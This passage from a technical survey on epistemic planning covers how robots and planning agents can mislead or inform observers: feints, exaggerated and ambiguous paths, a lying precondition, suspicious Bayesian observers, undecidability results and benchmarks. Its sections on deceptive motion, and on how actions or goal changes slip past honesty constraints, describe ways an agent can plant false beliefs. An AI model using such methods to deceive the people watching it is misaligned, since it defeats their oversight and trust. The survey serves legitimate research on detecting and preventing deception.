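O must also not suspect that R's objective has changed. Suppose R always starts by going left, toward A, or right, toward B, and O thinks R signals its real goal with probability $q$ and otherwise feints. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, then after a left move O's probability for A is $q$. When $q = 0.5$, O learns nothing, and when $q$ is lower, a left move is evidence for B. So if someone gives R a deceptive objective, R's old predictions of O's inferences hold only while O's opinion of R stays the same, and R needs a new model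 of O if O finds out.

A simplified game of Liar's Dice shows what happens when everyone expects some lying. Player 1 bets on heads, tosses a coin, looks at it in secret and announces heads or tails. Announcing tails concedes the bet. If player 1 announces heads, player 2 can give up or raise the stakes and challenge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues calculate that player 1 should announce heads every time the coin lands heads and a third of the time when it lands tails.

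If player 2 knows this strategy, they can work out that an announcement of heads is true three times out of four. A lie that would fool a trusting listener therefore leaves player 2 with a well-founded belief that heads has a probability of 0.75. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that lying in such games doesn't create false beliefs.

### Building honesty into the actions

A designer can try to prevent deception by restricting the actions instead of the objective. Suppose every announcement of $\varphi$ in R's library has the precondition $B_R\varphi$. If R believes the key is on the shelf, it can't announce that the key is in the drawer, so no change to its goal formula can make it lie.

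This precondition requires R to believe what it says, which rules out bluffing but not honest mistakes. If someone has moved the key without R noticing, R can still say that it is in the drawer.

The restriction applies only to announcements. R can still make $\neg k \land B_O k$ true by ringing the bell and moving the key while O looks away. It can also start along the right-hand wall on its way to A. Doing nothing can mislead too, as in a puzzle van Ditmarsch mentions, where children must step forward if they know they have mud on their faces. A child who knows and stays put gives the others false information.

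Adding a similar precondition to movements would prevent feints but restrict R too much. If "right" required $g_B$, R couldn't take the right-hand route to A even when the other routes were blocked. R can compare an announcement's content with its own beliefs, but a movement has no fixed content, and what it conveys depends on what O infers from it.

To prevent misleading movements, the designer could instead require that $\neg g_B \land B_O g_B$ be false after every step. R could then take the right-hand route whenever O would understand why. But this rule works only if R predicts O's beliefs correctly. Like the objective, it is also a condition on the outcome, so anyone able to replace the objective could probably remove the rule.

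### Informing a friend while confusing an adversary

A single plan can be transparent to one observer and obscure to another. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner for a friend and an adversary, introduced earlier with the delivery truck, updates both observers' beliefs by the same rule. Only their sensors and the planner's aims for them differ. The search ranks each step by an estimate of the work remaining, where lower is better:

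$$h = h_{\text{true goal}}(s) + h_{\text{decoys}}(b_X) - h_{\text{other goals}}(b_F)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, and $b_X$ and $b_F$ are the sets of states that the adversary and the friend consider possible. The plus sign favours steps that bring the adversary's set closer to containing decoy goals, and the minus sign favours steps that keep the friend's set away from goals the actor doesn't have.

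In one test domain, the actor moved around an 8-by-8 grid. The adversary could tell only whether each step was vertical or horizontal. The friend could tell only whether it was in the north/east group or the south/west group. When the actor stepped north, the adversary learned that it had gone north or south, and the friend learned that it had gone north or east.

Kulkarni and colleagues generated 30 problems in each of six domains. In the three simpler domains, which had three candidate goals per problem, integer programming separated the two observers' conclusions best. The heuristic search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers was fastest but separated them least.

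Integer programming couldn't handle the three larger domains, which had five candidate goals per problem. In those domains, the search had to leave the adversary with at least three possible goals and the friend with at most three. It exceeded the 20-minute limit on 7 of the 90 problems.

| Domain | Average goal difference (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|
| blocks world | 0.26 |
| logistics | 0.24 |
| driverlog | 0.36 |

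With five goals, a score of 0.25 means the adversary has one more possible goal left than the friend. The separation was therefore modest, even though the friend had more informative sensors in these domains. Planning for only one observer did worse, and sometimes left the friend with more possible goals than the adversary. All observers were simulated.

### Deceptive motion in front of people

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa tested deceptive movement on people in the seven studies of *Deceptive Robot Motion*. They first asked six untrained people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc with two or three possible goals. The untrained participants exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal in about two thirds of the main scenarios. They switched between goals in 14% of cases and kept the path ambiguous in about 5%.

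The planner could produce all three strategies from the same posterior. It used measures much like those in Suttle and colleagues' planner for exaggeration and ambiguity, and for switching it alternated between raising one goal's probability and raising the other's.

In an online study, 234 people each watched part of one path and guessed where the disc was going. Exaggerated paths by the planner, the animator and one of the untrained participants all fooled people significantly more than a straight path did. Near the end of the planner's path, 65% of viewers identified the right goal. The untrained participant's path fooled people longer because the disc hovered around the wrong goal before heading for the right one.

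A study of another 313 people compared the planner's three strategies. Exaggeration fooled them most, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were unsure, as intended, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the disc was heading for one goal or the other, even though it was moving straight up the middle. People can therefore draw a mistaken conclusion from a plan that leaves the modelled observer undecided.

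The method also worked on a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Some of the people it fooled said that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient for reaching the other bottle. The planner assumes that observers reason this way and exploits it.

A robot can also use the model to avoid misleading anyone. Before it moves, it can check whether its planned path would suggest the wrong goal and choose another path if so.

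### Where the symmetry ends

A planner can use the same model for transparency and deception, but deception is often harder to carry out. In the hall, a signal adds 1 to the cost of R's plan and a feint adds 4. *Deceptive Robot Motion* notes that when there are two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception generally takes.

We can see this by changing the hall so that the wrong side adds only 2 to the journey instead of 4. A feint then lengthens the journey less, but a move to the left is also weaker evidence for A. With $\beta = 1$, O's probability for A after that move falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and O's probability for B after a feint to the right is also only 0.73.

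R's arrival at its goal confirms an honest signal but exposes a feint, so deception has to achieve its purpose before then, for instance by getting O to guard the wrong door. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that some reasons for hiding a plan, such as evading a pursuer, disappear once the plan is complete.

A cooperative actor can prepare its observer in advance. In *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments*, Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues (2024) plan a set of paths that overlap as little as possible, then give the observer a table matching sequences of sightings to destinations. In their example, a warehouse supervisor may start watching a robot at any point on its journey and sees it only where there are sensors. Once the sequence of sightings matches only one destination in the table, the supervisor knows for certain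 where the robot is going.

A deceptive actor can't share its real table. It could share a false one, but the observer would have reason to doubt it after the first wrong prediction. However, when there are several candidate goals, a deceptive actor can choose the most convincing decoy, whereas a legible actor has only one true goal to convey.

Repetition also makes deception harder. In the last study of *Deceptive Robot Motion*, 51 people each watched six episodes and saw the disc's real destination at the end of each. One group saw a disc that always exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal, and another saw one whose path always stayed ambiguous. For a third group, the disc took a deceptive path in the first episode, then chose at random between deceptive and legible paths with equal probability.

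In the first episode, exaggeration fooled everyone, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth, exaggeration was significantly less effective than ambiguity. The mixed strategy caused the most wrong guesses overall. Its legible episodes seem to have kept people believing the disc's signals, which made the later deceptions more effective.

### Is a false belief enough for deception?

So far, we have counted R as misleading O whenever $\neg g_B \land B_O g_B$ is true. Many definitions of lying and deception also require an intention. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues follow Augustine's account from around 395 and define lying that $p$ as communicating $p$ while believing that $p$ is false, with the intent to be believed.

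The formula doesn't capture this. Suppose boxes block the left and middle routes and O doesn't know. R wants only to reach A, so it takes the only route still open. O concludes that R is going to B. The formula is true, even though R wasn't trying to give O that belief.

A lie can also result in no false beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the untruthfulness condition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, but the statement may be true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) describes two friends who are unsure whether to go to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both decide to go, and each friend's belief about the other becomes true.

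One answer is that a planner's intention lies in its goal, not in the final state. Suppose one robot has the goal $at_A$ and another has the goal $at_A \land m$, where $m$ records that O believed B after the first move. When all three routes are open, the first robot takes the middle route, and the second goes right to give O the false belief. When boxes leave only the right-hand route open, both robots go right, and someone would have to inspect their goals to tell them apart.

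Another answer adds the intention to the logic. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest a second set of arrows for preference, separate from those for belief. If $D_R\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in all the worlds R most prefers, a lie that $p$ has the precondition

$$B_R\neg p \land D_R B_O p$$

This rules out someone who says something false without wanting anyone to believe it. But an agent can want a result without acting to bring it about. In the blocked hall, R might want O to suspect B and still go right only because it has no other route. To exclude such cases, the logic would also have to represent why R chose the action.

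van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intention out. He compares this with theories of belief revision, which describe how an agent takes in new information but not why it found the information acceptable. The omission is reasonable if the aim is to predict O's beliefs, since the intention doesn't affect them unless O suspects it. It is less reasonable if the aim is to decide whether R deceived O. Ågotnes and colleagues likewise acknowledge that logics with only belief operators don't model the intention behind a lie.

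Whether a movement can be a lie is also debatable. The encyclopedia's untruthfulness condition applies to statements, and a turn to the right isn't obviously a statement. Augustine's definition more broadly covers anyone who thinks one thing and expresses another "in words, or by signs of whatever kind". A feint might be a lie under his definition if R uses the turn as a sign, while moving the key behind O's back would deceive O without a lie.

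People who face a deceptive robot don't agree about its intentions either. In one study in *Deceptive Robot Motion*, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle a robot arm would grab and take that bottle before the arm did. After the arm made a deceptive movement, seven thought the robot had meant to deceive them, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Average trust in the robot fell significantly, but one participant who thought the deception was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it hadn't broken the rules of the game.

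## How depth of nesting enters each formalism

The players who thought the robot arm had meant to deceive them had a belief about what it wanted them to believe. That belief has more layers than a guess about which bottle the arm would grab. A modeller can put such layers in three places, and "depth" can refer to any of them.

The modal depth of a formula is the number of belief operators stacked inside one another. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, define it by these rules, where $p$ is any basic fact:

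$$
\begin{aligned}
md(p) &= 0 & md(\varphi \land \psi) &= \max\{md(\varphi), md(\psi)\} \\
md(\neg\varphi) &= md(\varphi) & md(B_i\varphi) &= 1 + md(\varphi)
\end{aligned}
$$

$g_A$ has depth 0, $B_O g_A$ has depth 1 and $B_R B_O g_A$ has depth 2. The goal $at_A \land B_O g_A$ has depth 1, because a conjunction is as deep as its deeper conjunct.

The reasoning level is a property of an agent rather than of a formula. It is the number of rounds of "the actor models the observer, who models the actor" in that agent's model. A keyhole observer is at level 0 because it models the robot as ignoring the observer. A robot that plans a feint to mislead a keyhole observer is at level 1.

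The planner's bound is the greatest modal depth that a planning program tracks. With a bound of 1, a program can check $B_O g_A$ but not $B_R B_O g_A$.

A formula can be nested more deeply than the reasoning it requires. In the hall, R always knows its own goal and O knows this, so $B_O B_R g_A$ is true exactly when $B_O g_A$ is. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in an environment, guards against this in tasks whose goals specify what agents should know about each other's knowledge. It counts a goal's depth as valid only if the outermost agent can't see the relevant fact and has to rely on messages or inference. If both agents are in the same room, the outer one watches the inner one act. In a manual check of 50 random tasks, 49 had a valid depth.

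### A deeper goal doesn't make O suspicious

Suppose R is going to A and the modeller replaces the goal $B_O g_A$ with $B_O B_R B_O g_A$ (O believes that R believes that O believes that R's goal is A). In the plausibility model of the hall, R makes the same move for both goals, although the deeper one may look suited to a shrewder observer. After R goes left, O ranks $w_A$ above $w_B$, so $B_O g_A$ is true in both worlds. Both agents therefore believe $B_O g_A$, both believe that the other believes it, and so on, so moving left satisfies the goal at every depth of nesting.

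The longer formula changes what R wants but not how O interprets R's moves. That interpretation depends on the event model in the logic and on the likelihood in the probabilistic approach. A modeller who wants a suspicious observer has to change the corresponding component.

### A Bayesian observer who expects some feints

Suppose O thinks that a share $q$ of robots are feinters, which always make the first move that points to the other goal. A feinter goes right if its goal is A and left if its goal is B. The other robots choose by the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$. The likelihoods of a move to the right are then

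$$P(\text{right} \mid A) = (1-q) \times 0.013 + q, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid B) = (1-q) \times 0.265$$

With $q = 0.1$, these are about 0.112 and 0.239, and O's posterior for A is 0.32.

| Share of feinters, q | O's probability for A after right | O's probability for A after left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A small share of feinters has a large effect because other robots with goal A hardly ever turn right. When $q = 0.1$, feinters make about nine in ten of the right turns by robots with that goal.

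Suspicion harms an honest robot as much as a deceptive one. With $q = 0.1$, a truthful move to the left raises O's probability for A to only 0.68, and with $q = 0.2$ it gives O no information about the goal. The same calculation gives O's probability that R is a feinter. With $q = 0.1$, this rises to 0.29 after a move to either side and falls to zero after a move to the middle, which a feinter never chooses. A robot that moves to one side to make its goal clearer therefore looks less trustworthy.

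The figure of 0.68 appeared earlier for an observer who expects a clumsier robot ($\beta = 0.25$) but no feints. After one move in the hall, the two observers have almost the same beliefs about R's goal. Their beliefs would differ more if the wrong side added 10 to the journey instead of 4. A feint towards B would then raise the probability of B to 0.90 for the observer who expects clumsiness, but only to 0.71 for the one who expects feints.

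When $q$ is above about 0.20, a move to one side becomes evidence for the goal on the other side. A robot that is going to A but wants O to believe it is going to B should therefore go left, which is also the shorter detour. An observer who expected this double bluff would need another likelihood.

| Agent | Reasoning level | What it assumes | What it does in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain robot | 0 | nothing about O | usually takes the middle route |
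| keyhole observer | 0 | R is a plain robot | takes right as a sign of B |
| feinting robot | 1 | O is a keyhole observer | goes right on its way to A |
| suspicious observer | 1 | more than a fifth of robots feint | takes right as a sign of A |
| double-bluffing robot | 2 | O is suspicious | goes left on its way to A |

The feinting robot and the double-bluffing robot have the same belief goal, $B_O g_B$, with a modal depth of 1.

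Treating honesty as a fixed trait of each robot is a simplification, but research on people gives it some support. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, some people tell the truth whatever the payoff, while others lie regardless.

### Suspicion in the logic

In the earlier event model for a move to the left, O took even a feigned move for an honest one. To make O suspicious, the modeller gives O arrows from each event, honest or feigned, to both events. O then considers both goals possible after R goes left.

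This observer can't learn anything about R's character, because the worlds don't record it. Let $h$ stand for "R is honest". The model now needs four worlds, one for each combination of goal and honesty, and the move to the right has the precondition

$$(h \land g_B) \lor (\neg h \land g_A)$$

After R goes right, two worlds remain. In one, an honest robot is going to B, and in the other, a dishonest robot is going to A. If R then stops at A and O takes this as proof of R's goal, only the second world remains, so O believes $\neg h$. If R goes right at the start of a later journey, O will conclude that it is going to A.

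These worlds have no counterpart to $q$. O is undecided after the move to the right whether it thinks that one robot in five feints or one in a thousand. A plausibility order allows for slightly more variation:

| O's ranking before the move | O's belief after right | Bayesian observer who leans the same way |
|---|---|---|
| honest robots more plausible | B | q below 0.20 |
| both equally plausible | none | q about 0.20 |
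| dishonest robots more plausible | A | q above 0.20 |

The first row may be the most realistic for people. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites the Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth, and notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception. A feint fools this observer completely the first time. But the model still contains worlds where the robot is dishonest, so O can come to believe that one of them is the actual world once R arrives at A.

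### When R isn't sure how O thinks

In these models R knows exactly how suspicious O is. An interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, lets R be uncertain about this too. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that can't see the state of the world directly and keeps probabilities over the possible states. In the interactive version, the agent also keeps probabilities over possible models of the other agent. Miura and Zilberstein write it for an actor $i$ and an observer $j$ as

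$$\langle IS_i, A_{ij}, \Omega_i, T_{ij}, O_i, R_i \rangle, \qquad IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Each interactive state in $IS_i$ combines a state of the world with a model of the observer. That model describes what the observer can sense, what it has done and seen so far, and how it acts on that history. The formalism also specifies the joint actions, the observations the actor can receive, the probabilities of state changes and of observations, and the actor's reward.

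After each step, the actor takes each interactive state it considers possible and predicts what the observer would do, how the world would change, and what the observer would then see. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities of these states to fit its own observation.

The model of the observer can be simple, such as a fixed set of rules. It can also be another interactive POMDP that contains a model of the actor, and so on down to a fixed depth. This depth corresponds to the reasoning level. For example, R might initially assign a 70% probability to O being a keyhole observer and 30% to O being suspicious. If R feints towards B and O then guards the door to A, R has reason to think that O is suspicious.

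Miura and Zilberstein prove that their observer-aware MDP is equivalent to an interactive POMDP under five assumptions:

1. The observer is passive. Its only available action is to do nothing.
2. The actor knows how the observer senses the world and how it responds to what it has seen.
3. The observer sees every state of the world and every action the actor takes.
4. The actor sees every state of the world.
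5. The reward has the form it takes in an observer-aware MDP, so it can depend on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

The second assumption leaves only one possible model of the observer at the start. The third and fourth mean that the actor sees everything the observer sees, so it can extend the observer's history correctly. After every step, one interactive state has probability 1. The actor can therefore calculate what the observer believes instead of tracking a range of possible beliefs.

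An observer who can close a door breaks the first assumption. Strictly speaking, so does the pedestrian in Miura and Zilberstein's crossing example, who walks while the car approaches. Miura and Zilberstein treat the pedestrian as ignoring the car, and argue that this is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian. The model by Lepers and colleagues drops the third assumption by letting the observer see only part of the route.

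A suspicious observer with a known $q$ satisfies all five. The modeller only has to expand the set of types $\Theta$ from two members to four, one for each combination of goal and honesty. Miura and Zilberstein point out that their framework allows different belief functions and can plan for an observer who reasons recursively about the actor. The reasoning level is then part of the belief function $B$, and the actor's reward stays the same.

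The full interactive model is still useful when the observer's reactions matter. An actor that can predict them may decide not to signal if a clearer plan wouldn't help the observer.

### Wanting O to notice the intention

When R goes left to make its goal clear, a keyhole observer gets the right answer but treats the detour as a small mistake. R may want more than this. It may want O to understand that the detour is a message. Let $D_R\varphi$ mean that R wants $\varphi$, as in the earlier definition of a lie. The two aims then differ in what O should think of R's intention:

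| Aim | O's belief about the goal | O's belief about R's intention |
|---|---|---|
| open communication | $B_O g_A$ | $B_O D_R B_O g_A$ |
| a feint towards B | $B_O g_B$ | $\neg B_O D_R B_O g_B$ |

The formula $B_O D_R B_O g_A$ means "O believes that R wants O to believe that R's goal is A". If wanting counts as a layer, the formula describes a third-order goal.

Open communication works better if O recognises the intention, because O can then treat the move as a deliberate choice. A feint usually fails if O recognises it, since O would wonder why R wanted so much to be seen heading for B. In a spoken lie, however, the speaker wants the listener to recognise the wish to inform, and hides only that the statement is false. Honest hints can be covert too, as when someone leaves a document where a colleague will find it.

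People often signal that they are about to communicate. *Social cognition* describes a mother who makes eye contact with her infant, looks at an object and points to it, then names it. The eye contact is an "ostensive" gesture, which tells the infant that something meant for it will follow. In one experiment, infants saw an adult turn on a light by touching a box with their head. They quickly learned to do the same if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise.

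A planner could represent eye contact as an event that both agents notice and that rules out the worlds in which R isn't trying to communicate. The modeller would still have to describe how O's interpretation of a move changes once O knows that the move is a message.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a demonstrator who chooses a path $j$ by how strongly it would convince an observer of the true goal $G$:

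$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid G) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(G \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(G \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

Here $P_{\text{observe}}$ is a keyhole observer's posterior. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers the clearest path.

For the first move in the hall, with $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives a 64% chance that a robot showing that its goal is A goes left, compared with 27% for a robot that is just going to A. An observer who knows they are watching a demonstration can use the same formula as their likelihood. With $\alpha = 2$, this observer assigns A a probability of 0.998 after a move to the left, compared with 0.95 for the keyhole observer.

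In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Ho and colleagues counted how often people approached two of the goals from the side that best distinguished each from the other goals. Out of three trials per goal, people whose bonus depended on a partner did so 1.82 times on average, and the others 1.05 times.

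Reaching the goal already revealed it, so the clearer path wasn't strictly necessary. On the way to the third goal, people who were showing also took a path with several changes of direction more often, which the model hadn't predicted. They may have been signalling that they were heading diagonally towards the goal.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or carried a penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. A standard learning algorithm inferred the value of the tiles better from these demonstrations, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task. A keyhole observer can therefore learn more from a demonstration without recognising that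 it is meant to communicate. *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, extends this work to observers who interpret communicative demonstrations.

### Deception and scepticism at higher levels

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate a buyer whose actions give a seller information about the buyer's preferences. Both agents maximise their reward and can reason recursively about each other. Buyers deceive by selectively distorting their signals, and sellers respond sceptically by reinterpreting or ignoring them, though neither behaviour is programmed in.

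Savvy buyers reduce the mutual information between their preferences and their actions, which measures how much their actions reveal about their preferences. The hall shows why a deceiver would want to do this. If A and B are equally likely, a robot that always signals honestly reveals one bit, which is enough to identify its goal. So does a robot that always feints, because an observer who knows its habit can reverse the signal. A robot that always takes the middle route, or tosses a fair coin to choose between signalling and feinting, reveals nothing about its goal.

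Too much suspicion can hurt the observer. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, deception can succeed and scepticism is justified when the agents' reasoning is well matched. But overly cautious agents wrongly conclude that an honest partner is trying to trick them, and lose rewards as a result. The paper suggests that paranoia may come from applying strategic reasoning too widely rather than from a lack of it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection to reduce deception in a cognitive hierarchy.

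### An observer who learns from experience

O can also become suspicious just by seeing how R's journeys end. Suppose O first estimates $q$ from one feint in 20 journeys. If R feints on the next four journeys, the estimate rises to 5 in 24, or about 0.21. On the fifth journey, a move to the right no longer makes O lean towards B.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners against an observer of this kind over 400 journeys on grid maps with five possible goals. The observer is a neural network first trained to recognise goals from shortest paths. On each journey it sees roughly the first half of the path and guesses the goal. It is then shown the true goal and the whole path, and adjusts itself.

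A planner that always used the same kind of ambiguous path deceived the observer fairly well at first, but the observer soon learned to recognise its paths. A planner that adapted after every journey also became less effective, because it was always responding to the observer as it had been before its latest update. Cao and colleagues' own planner also adjusts its starting strategy every two journeys to account for how the observer is likely to learn. It kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other planner throughout the 400 journeys, although its paths were slightly longer.

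In a harder test, a pirate chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. Every planner became easier to catch after more journeys, but the one that anticipated learning was caught least often, and its results worsened more slowly.

The planner received the observer's probabilities after every journey, which a real deceiver rarely would, and the observer was a program, not a person. Still, the experiment shows that an observer can learn to see through deception without any beliefs about what the actor wants it to think, since the network only learns which paths tend to end at which goals.

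### Why unlimited nesting makes planning undecidable

Plan existence is whether some sequence of the available actions achieves the goal. It is undecidable for unrestricted epistemic planning, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every task. Bolander and Andersen proved this in 2011 for tasks with three agents and actions that change facts. Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, show that the problem remains undecidable when actions change only what agents know, even with two agents whose knowledge meets the S5 conditions.

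The proof uses nesting as memory. A chain of $n + 1$ worlds represents the number $n$, and actions lengthen or shorten the chain. With a few such chains, a plan can simulate a simple kind of computer, and it reaches the goal only if that computer stops. No program can determine in general whether such a computer will stop, so none can determine in general whether a plan exists.

Single-agent epistemic planning is decidable if the agent is aware of what it doesn't know or believe, as the S5 and KD45 conditions guarantee. Every formula about such an agent is equivalent to one with a modal depth of at most 1, so the planner has only finitely many different states to consider.

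Achilleos proves that plan existence is undecidable for two or more agents even if the actions change no facts and their preconditions have a modal depth of at most 1. This settled the last open case of its kind. The problem is decidable when all preconditions and effects concern only facts. The hall example falls into this decidable class if the modeller builds goal inference into preconditions such as $g_A$. Adding an action that R can perform only when $B_O g_A$ is true would take it out of that class.

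### Planners that limit nesting

Bolander and colleagues make planning manageable by limiting the depth of the formulas the planner can reason about. After every action, their algorithm replaces the epistemic state with the smallest one that agrees with it on all formulas up to depth $b$. For example, a chain of worlds in which the same facts hold can shrink to a single world with an arrow to itself, if the chain is too long for formulas of depth $b$ to reach its end. The algorithm starts with $b$ equal to the modal depth of the goal and raises it each time it finds no plan.

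The bound may have to be much greater than the depth of the goal. If the goal has depth $o$, the preconditions and effects have depth at most $c$, and a plan with at most $u$ actions exists, the algorithm is certain to find a plan when

$$b = cu + o$$

Each action can use up $c$ levels, because the planner has to check its precondition in a simplified state. Reaching a goal of depth 1 through ten actions with preconditions of depth 1 may therefore need a bound of 11. If the actions concern only facts, a bound equal to the goal's depth is enough.

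Each extra level is very expensive. With $p$ facts and $a$ agents, the number of states that formulas up to depth $h$ can tell apart is at most

$$N_0 = 2^p, \qquad N_h = 2^{\,p + a N_{h-1}}$$

For two facts and two agents, this gives 4 states at depth 0, 1,024 at depth 1 and about $10^{617}$ at depth 2. Bolander and colleagues describe the algorithm as $(b+1)$-EXPTIME-complete. Their proof gives the upper bound, a running time of at most a tower of $b + 1$ exponentials. They also prove that epistemic planning is tractable if the number of agents, number of facts, goal depth, action depth and plan length all have fixed limits.

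These are worst cases, and a low bound can save a great deal of time. In one test, an agent has to turn on several switches, each watched by a different supervisor. Nobody else notices, so the agents' beliefs about each other become more complicated with every switch. But the goal involves only the switches, so the algorithm can ignore those beliefs. With eight switches it took 16 seconds, while a standard search took 5 minutes. With nine it took 3 minutes, while the standard search reached its 30-minute limit without finishing.

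*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) restricts the form of formulas as well as their depth. Its planner, RP-MEP, plans from one agent's point of view. It stores only basic facts or their negations, each preceded by a limited number of operators. Each operator means either that an agent believes what follows or that the agent considers it possible. With two agents and two facts, there are 52 such formulas up to depth 2.

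The method treats each of these formulas as an ordinary fact and passes the task to a classical planner. It adds effects to the actions so that the facts stay consistent with the rules of belief. For instance, an action that makes O believe $g_A$ must also stop O from considering $\neg g_A$ possible. Checking whether a formula follows from the stored ones takes polynomial time.

In exchange, the planner can't store a belief that contains "or". This matters for goal inference because an observer's list of candidate goals is such a belief, such as "R's goal is A, B or C". With two goals the modeller can treat B as "not A", but with three or more has to encode the connection between them by hand. Greater depth also slows planning in practice, as RP-MEP's times in the tests by Shvo and colleagues showed.

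### Comparing the costs

Miura and Zilberstein ask whether an actor watched by a Bayesian observer has a policy that achieves at least a given expected reward within a time limit. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can explore the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory. The problem is still hard because the observer's belief can record the actor's past choices. For example, once a type's probability drops to zero, it stays there. The problem is NP-hard even if actions are deterministic and the actor must always take the same action in the same state.

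| Problem | Limit on nesting | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| epistemic planning with two or more agents | none | undecidable |
| epistemic planning by Bolander and colleagues' algorithm | modal depth $b$ | at most $b+1$ stacked exponentials in time |
| observer-aware MDP with a Bayesian observer | a fixed rule for the observer's inference | PSPACE-complete |
| interactive POMDP | a finite reasoning level | considered doubly exponential |

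The PSPACE result applies to plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the task, while general epistemic planning allows plans of any length. With a fixed limit on length, epistemic planning would be decidable too, because a program could try every sequence of actions up to that limit. The table therefore doesn't show that probability is easier to plan with than logic.

The tasks also contain different information. An observer-aware MDP includes a table of the probability of each move for each type of actor. The complexity result assumes this table is given, and Miura and Zilberstein's reported running times exclude the time spent computing the values behind it. Their observer has beliefs only about the actor's type. An epistemic state also records what every agent believes about every other agent's beliefs, so the planner has far more to track.

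### Recent benchmarks

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how planners perform on typical problems. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, test a planner that places no restrictions on nesting. They train a neural network that takes the worlds and arrows of an epistemic state as input and estimates how many actions the state is from the goal. The planner uses these estimates to explore the most promising states first. The table compares this planner with breadth-first search, which explores all shorter plans before longer ones. The last three rows give averages over the middle half of the results, for problems that both methods solved.

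| Measure | Learned estimate | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| problems solved in 10 minutes | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 |
| states explored | 64 | 242 |
| time | 1.0 s | 0.9 s |
| actions in the plan | 7 | 6 |

The network reduced the number of states to about a quarter but saved no time, because evaluating each state took longer. Briglia and colleagues expect evaluating many states at once to be faster. A network trained on two domains solved 64 of 75 problems, compared with 37 to 62 for four hand-designed estimates.

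In one domain, the problems differ only in how deeply the beliefs are nested. These problems gave the network little to learn from. Both methods solved six of the seven problems, and the learned estimate reduced the average number of states only from 14 to 10.

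## Systems that plan over nested beliefs, and how they performed

Those benchmarks measure how quickly a planner finds a plan once someone has written down the goal and everyone's beliefs. A working system also has to infer what others intend and keep track of what they have seen. Several recent systems do this for agents that cooperate. Each has to predict what another agent believes about a plan or a goal, as R does in the hall, though none of them tries to mislead anyone.

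### A robot that checks whether a person's plan will work

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, describe a humanoid robot, Pepper, that helps people whose plans rest on a false belief. Pepper watches and infers goals, as O does, but then also acts. In the main example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too. Alice then comes back and takes a can of soup from cabinet 3. The system responds in four steps:

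1. The epistemic planner RP-MEP updates everyone's beliefs after each action. Alice was out of the room when Bob moved the bowl, so Pepper believes that she still believes it is in cabinet 1.
2. The epistemic plan recogniser that Shvo and colleagues built in 2020 infers that Alice is making soup, because taking the can would be a wasted step if she wanted coffee. It also returns her presumed plan, which is to get the bowl from cabinet 1.
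3. RP-MEP finds a plan for Alice that would work according to Pepper's own beliefs, which is to get the bowl from cabinet 2.
4. The planner looks for actions by Pepper after which Pepper and Alice agree about both plans.

The fourth step has its own belief goal. Let $R$ be the robot, $H$ the human, $G_H$ the human's goal and $\Pi$ the set containing the two plans. A plan $\pi$ is valid if it would achieve the goal. The formula is then

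$$\bigwedge_{\pi \in \Pi} \Big[ \big(B_R B_H\, valid(\pi, G_H) \land B_R\, valid(\pi, G_H)\big) \lor \big(B_R B_H \neg valid(\pi, G_H) \land B_R \neg valid(\pi, G_H)\big) \Big]$$

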